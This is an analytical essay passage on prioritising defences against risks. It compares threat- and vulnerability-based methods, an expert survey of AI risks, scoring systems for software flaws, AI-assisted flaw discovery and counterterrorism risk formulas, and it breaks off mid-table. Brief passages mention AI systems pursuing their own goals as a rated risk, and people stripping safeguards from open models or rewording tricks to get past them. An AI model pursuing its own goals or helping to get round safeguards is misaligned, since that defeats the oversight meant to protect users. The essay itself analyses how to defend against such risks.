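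But few measures are as general as the example suggests. Paper triage lets staff keep seeing patients during an outage, but it doesn't help patients whose records a gang has stolen. If most of the harm from attacks at Hospital B came from stolen records, the drills would save little more than 3 patients and would no longer be justified. Analysts should check that a general measure works against the largest losses before recommending it.

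### Asking 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the world's exposure to risks such as AI concentrating power in a few hands, because nobody can observe that exposure directly. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

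The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. The list came from an existing taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure was how much a group's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity was how much the group would be harmed, directly or indirectly, if the danger materialised. Experts had to allow for a group's capacity to cope when they judged sensitivity, because the definition did not include it separately. The experts rated seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors from 1 (not at all vulnerable)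 to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

AI users, and people affected by AI who do not use it, received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. AI developers typically received 3 to 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage but not the direct harms. Companies that supply computing power and data received 2 on most risks. For responsibility, experts gave ratings of 4 to 5 on most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to the bodies that govern AI, but only 2 to 3 to affected people. In the experts' view, the people with the most to lose are therefore poorly placed to prevent the harm, so a funder who wants to protect them may have to pay for work at AI companies or regulators.

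Information, national security and finance were rated the most vulnerable sectors. The information sector, which includes publishing and telecommunications, was especially vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy. National security was especially vulnerable to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. Finance scored high for fraud, security flaws in AI systems and AI failures. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and accommodation, mostly received 2 or 3.

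If almost every risk scores 4 or 5, the ratings for users and affected people barely help to rank them. The scores are this similar partly because the categories are broad. "Affected stakeholder" includes a patient misjudged by a triage tool, a pensioner deceived by a cloned voice and a worker who could lose their job, and some member of so large a group is highly vulnerable to almost anything. Narrower groups would probably give more varied scores. A single rating for "patients", for instance, would hide a triage tool's poor performance with second-language speakers.

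The sector ratings vary more and are more useful, though mainly to someone responsible for a particular sector. A health regulator could use them to put overreliance on AI near the top of its list. A philanthropic funder with no particular sector would learn where to look for harm, but not which of the 24 risks to reduce first.

To rate severity, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks and one in which they take pragmatic and cost-effective ones. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity in the scenario without new measures.

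| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5, without new measures | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

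Without new measures, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%: three from the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation), plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

The order of the top five risks means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and the 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap even between dangerous capabilities and false information. The ranking also depends on the question asked. When every expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI came eighth by that measure but twentieth by severity.

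Between the two scenarios, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by about 10 percentage points and the chance from power centralisation by 7. Saeri and colleagues caution that the larger falls may only reflect higher starting points, which leave more room to fall, or measures that are already under way. The gap between the scenarios therefore may not measure marginal risk reduction, or show that money spent on slowing an AI race would do more good. They did not specify the measures or their cost, so experts may have imagined very different policies. They also did not ask how tractable each risk is, which a funder would need to know to turn the severity scores into a budget.

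The percentages are averages of opinion. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records do. Worried experts may have been more likely to take part, and each expert mostly rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Most of the sample (79%) came from Europe or North America. The severity scale also puts very different harms on the same level, and the researchers suspect that a permanent authoritarian regime might be worse than the million deaths that share its level. Several categories are also very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state building autonomous weapons and one person misusing a chatbot, which would call for different defences.

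Johnston expects a vulnerability assessment to find dozens or hundreds of specific flaws, many of them cheap to fix. He thinks a short table of dangers with expensive remedies is usually a threat assessment under another name. By this test, the Delphi study is not really a vulnerability assessment. A funder can use it to choose which sectors to inspect, but it does not replace the inspection itself.

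### Adaptation and resilience

Other writers have applied the same reasoning to AI policy as a whole. The most sweeping argument predates current AI models. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) wrote about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. They observed that researchers tend to picture an existential catastrophe as the direct result of a single event, such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war. In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues argue that preventing these hazards is too narrow an aim, and that researchers should also study the vulnerabilities and exposures within human systems that could contribute to such a catastrophe.

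They add that concentrating on direct hazards could make humanity more susceptible to indirect ones. For example, a government might concentrate on keeping a dangerous AI model out of the wrong hands while the country's food distribution comes to depend on a few data centres. A long power failure could then do enormous damage without any dangerous model being involved. The argument is a good reason to look beyond the obvious disasters, but a funder cannot use it to choose between two vulnerabilities.

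Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that most work on advanced AI tries to control which capabilities companies develop and who can use them, and that this will get harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and the remaining restrictions hinder legitimate work, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

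Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from AI, taking as given its capabilities and how widely they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues look for places to intervene along the path from AI use to final damage. A company facing criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise the messages (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust the files they steal (remedy). The same three kinds of intervention apply when there is no adversary. If organisations gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, governments can restrict automation in high-stakes roles, require human approval, or remove an AI system that has made bad decisions.

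As AI changes, societies have to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They admit that the process can be slow, as it was when governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known. Societies may not have that much time to respond to AI.

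In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. The Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay lists the four kinds of policy they propose: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that defences need, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people remain in control of it.

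They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper calls nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one capable model leaks, the policy has failed for that model. Resilience spreads defences across society, so a hospital that can fall back on paper procedures is still protected when another organisation's defences fail.

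Resilience needs action and investment from far more actors than nonproliferation does, which the education writer Stephen Downes identifies in a commentary as the main objection considered in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A government can regulate a handful of AI companies with one law, but it cannot harden every hospital, water company and bank that way. The essay accepts that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking.

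The recommendation does not depend on the authors' view that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, rejects that premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders cannot safely slow down while adversaries speed up. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested." Its examples of resilience measures include DNA screening, plans for responding to cyberattacks, media literacy programmes and human oversight of AI decisions.

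### Weaknesses without end

The main objection to vulnerability-based prioritisation is that an analyst can always find another weakness, and the method has no rule for when to stop. Johnston himself writes that any large system has a "staggering number" of weaknesses, and that nobody can eliminate them all, or prove it if they did. The problem is worse at the scale of a country, because almost any improvement to hospitals, schools or power supplies would make people more resilient. Gandhi and colleagues could find gaps in Australia's preparations but had no standard for deciding when a gap was small enough.

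Ranking by the harm of a failure does not solve this, because it leaves out how often failures happen. In the regulator's example, a failure of the dosing checker harmed 30 patients and a failure of the triage tool harmed 10. If the dosing checker fails once a year and the triage tool six times, the yearly totals are 30 and 60, and the order reverses. The regulator can get the frequency of faults from maintenance records, but needs to know something about attackers to estimate the frequency of attacks. Advocates of adaptation and resilience measures recognise the need for such evidence. Bernardi and colleagues begin their planning with a threat model (an account of how a particular AI system could lead to harm) and want researchers to weigh the cost-effectiveness of each response. Gandhi and colleagues say that evidence on likelihood and severity should decide which risks their framework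 covers.

Marginal risk reduction provides a stopping rule, and it often needs only a rough idea of likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw would harm 30 patients if someone exploited it, and that the hospital's best alternative use of money spares 6 patients per $100,000. A complete repair is worth buying if the yearly chance of exploitation is above a break-even level:

*break-even chance = patients the money would spare elsewhere ÷ patients harmed if someone exploits the flaw*

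| Cost of the repair | Patients the money would spare elsewhere | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.3 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 6 | 20% |
| $500,000 | 30 | 100% |

The hospital should make the $5,000 repair unless it has good reason to think exploitation is very unlikely, and it can reject the $500,000 repair without studying any adversary. This supports Johnston's preference for fixing weaknesses where the repairs are cheap, as he thinks many are. The decision on the $100,000 repair depends on whether the chance of exploitation is closer to 10% or 30%, which the hospital can't determine by inspecting the flaw.

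Threat-based prioritisation keeps its list short by dropping attacks that have no known adversary, but this fails when an unknown adversary appears. A hospital that has made the cheap repairs has some protection even then, but it still can't tell which of the remaining flaws, which are expensive to fix, someone will exploit. For software, analysts can at least check their choices by comparing severity scores for published flaws with records of which flaws attackers later used.

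## How the two methods perform on software flaws

Software security offers the best available test of the two methods because it has many cases and a record of their outcomes. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of flaws a year in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found signs of exploitation for only 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, or 6.4%. It also cites research on hundreds of companies, in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. A typical company could therefore fix the flaws that attackers use if it knew which ones they were.

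### Five ways to rank a flaw

| Tool | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe the flaw is | A score from 0 to 10 |
| CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | Whether attackers have already used the flaw | Listed or not listed |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The chance that sensors will detect exploitation in the next 30 days | A probability, updated daily |
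| LEV (Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities) | The chance that sensors have already detected exploitation | A probability |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | Exploitation, technical impact, and the effect on essential work and the public | One of four instructions |

CVSS comes closest to vulnerability-based prioritisation. An analyst records how an attacker would reach the flaw, how complicated the attack would be and how much damage it would do to the system, and a formula turns these assessments into a score. A score of 7 or more counts as high and 9 or more as critical. Most users see only the base score, which describes the flaw itself. It does not rise when attackers start using the flaw, and it does not reflect how much a particular hospital depends on the software.

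The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the catalogue and orders federal agencies to fix every flaw on it, usually within two weeks. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, matters to the US government or critical infrastructure, and has a remedy. In December 2024 the catalogue held 1,228 flaws, about 0.5% of those published. The company VulnCheck keeps a wider list, which held 4,599 flaws according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Neither list ranks its entries by priority.

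EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on data from sensor networks that record which flaws attackers try to use. Its 2023 version had 1,477 inputs, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, published attack code and the CVSS ratings. It belongs with threat-based prioritisation because it ranks flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, although it contains no profile of any adversary.

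Mell and Spring proposed LEV, in a paper published by NIST, because EPSS has a blind spot. Its designers deliberately leave out the sensors' record of past attacks on a flaw, since including it made the model worse at spotting new targets. EPSS scores are therefore too low for flaws that attackers already use. LEV combines a flaw's old EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since its first score:

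*LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of a period, and the last one shrinks in proportion if that period is incomplete. Small chances add up over many periods, so a flaw that scores 5% in each of twelve periods, about a year, has a 46% chance of having been exploited (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). One of Mell and Spring's examples is a WordPress plugin flaw that never scored above 16% but had an LEV of 70% after twenty periods.

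Nobody knows how accurate LEV is, because the data needed to test it are not public. LEV also cannot replace a list of known cases. When Mell and Spring selected every flaw with an LEV above 10%, their selection included at most 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. They suggest giving a flaw 100% if it is on a list of known cases, and otherwise the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV.

SSVC, which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two methods. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

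1. Have attackers used the flaw, or has someone published a way to do so?
2. Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
3. Could an attacker automate the early stages of the attack?
4. How much would an attack affect essential work and public well-being?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. The fourth question covers the consequences that CVSS and EPSS leave out, since any flaw that threatens an essential function counts as high impact.

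*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes that answering manually for thousands of flaws is hard because it takes so much labour, and suggests that an AI model with well-structured prompts could supply the answers. *FORGE* (2026), however, cites an evaluation in which AI models consistently overrated flaws and agreed poorly with experts.

### Fixing one flaw in ten

Researchers compare these tools with three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that go to exploited flaws. Suppose a team's software has 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 50. If the team fixes 100 flaws, including 30 of those 50, its effort is 10%, its coverage is 60% and its efficiency is 30%. A team that picked 100 flaws at random would expect 10% coverage and 5% efficiency.

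The best-known comparison comes from Empirical Security, which builds EPSS. Its *Introducing EPSS v4*, released with that version in March 2025, compares the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more against an EPSS threshold that gives about the same coverage.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS above a matching threshold | 6% | about the same | 47% |

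The 2023 evaluation of EPSS's third version found a similar gap. At 82% coverage, the effort was 58.1% for CVSS and 7.3% for EPSS. In the same evaluation, a team that fixed only the flaws in CISA's catalogue would have had an efficiency of 53.2% but coverage of only 5.9%.

Most teams can't fix half of all published flaws, so it is more useful to compare the methods for a team that can fix one in ten. In the 2023 figures for December 2022, fixing 7.3% of flaws by EPSS would have caught 82% of those that attackers tried that month, and fixing about 15% would have caught 90%. A team fixing 10% by EPSS would therefore have caught between 82% and 90%. Fixing 13.7% by CVSS would have caught only 32%.

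In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test at the University of Milan. They took flaws published in two periods, reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, and removed the flaws already in CISA's catalogue. They then counted how many of the top-ranked flaws entered the catalogue over the next 180 days.

| Published | Flaws ranked | Fixed at one in ten | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
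|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 3,837 | 40 | 9 | 20 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 1,515 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

In the 2025 group, a team ranking by EPSS would have caught 20 of the 40 flaws, and a team ranking by CVSS fewer than a quarter. CVSS did better in the early 2026 group, which had 11 flaws. Random choice would have caught about 4 of the 40 and 1 of the 11. The work was inefficient in every case, and even the EPSS team in 2025 would have fixed 3,837 flaws to catch 20, or about 190 for each one caught.

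Part of the CVSS result depends on how the team breaks ties. CVSS allows at most 101 different scores, and 3,743 of the flaws from 2025 shared a score of 9.8. With a budget of 5% instead of 10%, a team would have had to choose 1,678 of its 1,919 flaws from that group by some rule other than severity. Martinuz and Ceravolo put the older flaws first and caught 5 of the 40. The best possible choice would have caught 9, compared with 16 for EPSS. At the same budget in early 2026, CVSS caught 4 and EPSS caught 3, but with other ways of breaking ties CVSS would have caught anywhere from 1 to 5.

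Ties matter less when the budget is one in ten, because it covers nearly the whole tied group. In early 2026, a random choice among the tied flaws would almost always have given CVSS four or five flaws out of 11, only one or two more than EPSS. That lead is too small to show that severity has become the better guide.

### Why the tests disagree

EPSS performed much better in its developers' tests than in Martinuz and Ceravolo's Milan test, largely because the tests measured different things. The developers ranked every published flaw and counted every one that attackers tried to exploit in the following month. Many of those flaws were old, had published attack code and had been exploited for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked only new flaws and removed those already known to be exploited, so the remaining attacks were harder to predict. The developers also judged EPSS by the same kind of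 sensor data that it learns from, whereas the Milan test used CISA's list, which includes fewer flaws and has its own rules for entry. EPSS is therefore probably better at predicting that attackers will keep using an established method than at predicting what they will try next.

Another critique makes EPSS look worse than it is. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that fewer than 20% of the flaws they studied in CISA's catalogue had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before CISA listed them. CVSS, by contrast, tended to give high scores to flaws that attackers later used. But a team with a fixed budget chooses what to repair by rank, and a flaw can rank high with a low score. In the 2023 evaluation, a score of 8.8% was enough to put a flaw among the top 7.3%. The finding is therefore a better argument against treating 50% as an alarm level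 than against using EPSS to decide which flaws to repair first.

Koscinski and colleagues also applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and another index to 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and found very little agreement among the four. Some disagreement is natural, because a severe flaw may not attract attackers. But with so little agreement, a team's choice of tool largely determines which flaws it fixes.

These tests all count exploited flaws, which EPSS is designed to predict, but none measures harm. A flaw that attackers try on thousands of websites with little damage counts the same as one used once to shut down a hospital. Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt, including failed ones. Their sensors mostly monitor public-facing networks and are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. A hospital that relied on EPSS alone could therefore neglect its infusion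 pumps because nobody was monitoring them for attacks.

EPSS can still help estimate the chance of exploitation, which a list of weaknesses lacks. In the earlier example, a $100,000 repair was worth buying if the yearly chance of exploitation at the hospital was above 20%. If the flaw has a steady EPSS score of 1%, the chance that sensors anywhere detect exploitation over a year is about 11%. The chance that attackers use it against this hospital is lower, so the hospital can reject the repair, provided that the sensors would detect such attacks. A steady score of 5% gives a yearly chance of 46% worldwide, which does not show whether the repair is worth buying, because most of those attacks would hit other targets.

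### AI has made flaws easier to find than to fix

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

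Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard, updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), shows how the numbers shrink from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
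| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Most of the reports (3,225) went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to how new its reports were, since its policy gives maintainers 90 days. That still applies to recent reports but no longer to those from the spring. Anthropic's other explanation was that maintainers were already overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

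In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data without seeing the details. More details have since appeared on the dashboard, and outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed. This result supports the claim that the flaws are real, but it doesn't show how many of them an attacker would want to use.

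Anthropic ranks its findings mainly by severity, and it has little choice. No one outside the project should know about a secret flaw, so there is no record of attacks on it. The most thoroughly tested threat-based tools are EPSS, which scores only published flaws with a CVE number, and CISA's catalogue, which also requires a CVE number. The dashboard lists 230 CVE records and 5,087 reported flaws, so these tools cannot yet help rank most of the flaws.

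Flaw reports are also arriving faster than the staff of NIST's National Vulnerability Database can analyse them. The database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, and until 2026 its staff aimed to analyse every entry. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The staff analysed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

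Since 15 April 2026 the staff have prioritised flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, as they already did for anything in CISA's catalogue. The database still lists the other flaws, but as "lowest priority", and NIST (2026) concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

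Teams that rank by CVSS already relied heavily on scores from organisations other than NIST, and they now rely on them more. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, about 60% of the flaws had such a score. When the researchers ignored those scores, the number of exploited flaws that ranking by CVSS caught at a 5% budget fell from 5 to 1 in the 2025 group and from 4 to 0 in the 2026 group.

### How much time defenders have

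Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts also give some idea of how quickly attackers move. Of the flaws published between March and December 2025, 132 entered CISA's catalogue within 210 days. CISA had listed 70 of these (53%) within seven days of publication and 92 (70%) within thirty. For flaws published in early 2026, the figures were 27 of 44 (61%) and 33 of 44 (75%). Attackers must have started using these flaws before CISA listed them, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has found evidence of its use.

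A team that installs patches once a month will therefore be late for most of these flaws, however well it ranks them. The rise from 53% to 61% could easily be chance, since the second group has only 44 flaws, so it is weak evidence that AI is speeding attackers up. Anthropic says that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting flaws, but its May update doesn't measure how attackers' timing has changed.

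### When writing an exploit becomes cheap

Past exploitation may predict future exploitation partly because skilled attackers are scarce. If only a few people can turn a flaw into a working attack, they will choose a few flaws and reuse their attacks. Once an AI system can write an attack for a few dollars, flaws that attackers used to ignore become usable, and past exploitation should become a worse guide to which flaws will be exploited next.

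Mell and Spring's five reasons why exploitation tends to continue offer a test of this argument. A past attack shows that the flaw is useful to attackers, that someone can build a working attack, that attackers can reach the flaw in real systems, and that security tools can detect the attack. Attackers also have little reason to abandon a tool that works. Cheap AI weakens the reason about building a working attack, because almost anyone could build one, and the reason about keeping a working tool, because a new one would cost so little. It does not change whether the flaw is useful and reachable or whether the attack is detectable.

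Suppose that 50 flaws are each worth $200,000 to attackers and another 250 are each worth $5,000. If an exploit costs $100,000 to write, attackers use only the first 50, and a team that fixes every flaw with a record of exploitation will cover them all. If the cost falls to $1,000, attackers use all 300. The team's list of past cases then covers only 17% of the exploited flaws, but 89% of their total value to attackers ($10 million of $11.25 million).

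That is reassuring only where attackers gain as much as their victims lose. A flaw worth $5,000 to a gang might be in the server that runs a hospital's triage tool. When exploits are cheap, a flaw's low value to attackers no longer protects the people who depend on the software, so exposure and the capacity to cope should count for more in the ranking.

The evidence so far does not show that prediction is failing. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test on data from 4 May 2026, using a scale on which random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect prediction 1. The fourth version of EPSS scored 0.514 and the fifth, which went live on 15 June, scored 0.633. However, the company helps to build EPSS and sells support for it, and the test came less than a month after Project Glasswing began, when few people had access to Mythos. The poor result for EPSS in early 2026 fits the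 argument that prediction is getting harder, but it is based on only 11 flaws. Attackers also still use old flaws, and Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old.

The argument could be tested over the next year. If cheap exploits are changing attackers' choices, a growing share of newly exploited flaws should have had low EPSS scores beforehand. Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on patching the right flaw in time, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. General measures like these work better than targeted ones when losses are spread over many causes, and cheap exploits would spread losses further.

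### Attacks on AI models

Researchers have also found many ways to exploit weaknesses in AI models. Older academic work concentrated on mathematical attacks, in which a researcher with access to a model calculates which tiny changes to an image or a file would make the model misclassify it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argued that actual attackers mostly use simpler tactics, and that companies had therefore given defences against the mathematical attacks a low priority.

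Most of the misuse that OpenAI and Google reported in 2025 took no knowledge of how a model works. It included opening a new account after a ban and asking questions that an administrator would routinely ask. However, Casper's count of altered open models shows that one technical attack, removing a model's safeguards, has spread. Once someone shares the altered model, other people can use it without any skill. A defender who ranked attacks by how often people use them would put account checks and open-model safeguards ahead of protection against mathematically altered images.

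This ranking rests on much weaker evidence than a ranking of software flaws. AI companies publish only selected cases, and unnoticed attacks on models leave no public trace. Users can also endlessly reword a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, whereas a numbered software flaw stays the same. Without a common list of attacks and dates of first use, nobody can calculate the coverage or efficiency of a defence.

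Most other AI harms have even less of a record. EPSS learns from about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, and its developers can check its forecasts 30 days later. Nobody has a comparable count of patients whom a triage tool misjudged, and no large-scale AI-assisted biological attack has occurred. EPSS's lead over CVSS in the larger tests is therefore not evidence that threat-based prioritisation would do better on those harms. Even for software, with 15,141 flaws to rank, 11 recorded outcomes were too few to show which method was better.

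## Dividing a budget between adaptive attackers and chance events

A defender who has studied both adversaries and weaknesses still has to combine the results, and the obvious way is to multiply:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. "Vulnerability" has a narrow meaning here, because exposure and the capacity to cope count towards the consequence. US agencies used methods built on these three quantities to choose which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Much of the theory about dividing a budget between attackers and chance events also comes from counterterrorism, whose researchers took up the problem after the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

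### Factors that move together

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula can put risks in the wrong order. One of his objections is that it ignores correlations among the three factors. Suppose a hospital compares its triage server with its pharmacy system. The security team guards the server well in half of all months and is short-staffed in the other half, and a gang can tell when the team is short-staffed.

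| | Chance of attack per month | Chance of success | Patients harmed by a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage server, well-guarded months | 0% | 10% | 100 |
| Triage server, short-staffed months | 20% | 90% | 100 |
| Triage server, average | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| Pharmacy system, every month | 10% | 60% | 100 |

The server should come before the pharmacy system. The gang attacks the server only in short-staffed months, when the expected harm is 20% × 90% × 100, or 18 patients. Over all months that averages 9 patients a month, compared with 6 for the pharmacy system. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets only 5 for the server and wrongly puts the pharmacy system first.

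The formula gives the right answer if the analyst enters 90% for the server, since that is the chance of success when an attack occurs. But an inspector who tests the server in random months will find 50%, and can get 90% only by knowing when the gang strikes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same point about attackers who wait for better conditions. Waiting makes their attacks less frequent but more likely to succeed, so the chance of success depends partly on the attacker.

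Cox also objects that adding individual scores does not give the combined risk. If a hospital has two data lines and needs only one, losing either line alone harms nobody, so each scores zero, but losing both could close the emergency department. The scores also do not show how much risk a given purchase would remove.

### An attacker who does some research first

Brown and Cox then show how the formula can misdirect a budget even when both sides start with the same accurate estimates. An attacker who wants only to succeed has the resources for one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000.

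A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, which has a 60% chance of success compared with 30% for plan A, and recommends guarding heavily against plan B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then carries it out. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker falls back on plan A, so the chance of a successful attack through plan A is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%.

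Guarding against plan B saves 900,000 lives whenever the attacker uses it, or 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 on average. Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack, or (0.6 + 0.12) × 800,000 = 576,000 on average. The split saves 36,000 more lives on average, even though plan B is still the more likely attack. The defences do not change the attacker's choice here, so the entire gain comes from insuring against something the attacker will know but the defender will not.

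The best defence depends on how much the attacker can find out. The table gives the expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's assumptions.

| What the attacker can research | No defence | Guard against A | Guard against B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 720,000 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans, using A if both would work | 720,000 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

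Guarding against plan B is best if the attacker can learn nothing. It is also best if research shifts the odds only a little, say from 60% to either 40% or 80% for plan B and from 30% to either 25% or 35% for plan A, because the attacker would choose plan B whatever the research found. More generally, the split is better once the chance of a successful attack through plan A exceeds one-eighth of the chance through plan B. A defender who has no idea what the attacker can research might choose the option with the smallest worst case, which is the split. It leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for guarding against plan B. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, however, the split leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding against plan B.

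Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since the attacker then sometimes gives up. Under their own assumptions, however, this research reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 72% but raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 100%, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented cases, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with only 11% of 1,011 type B attacks, so the defender strengthens defences against A. But the attackers know that some of them are elite and some are ordinary.

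| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
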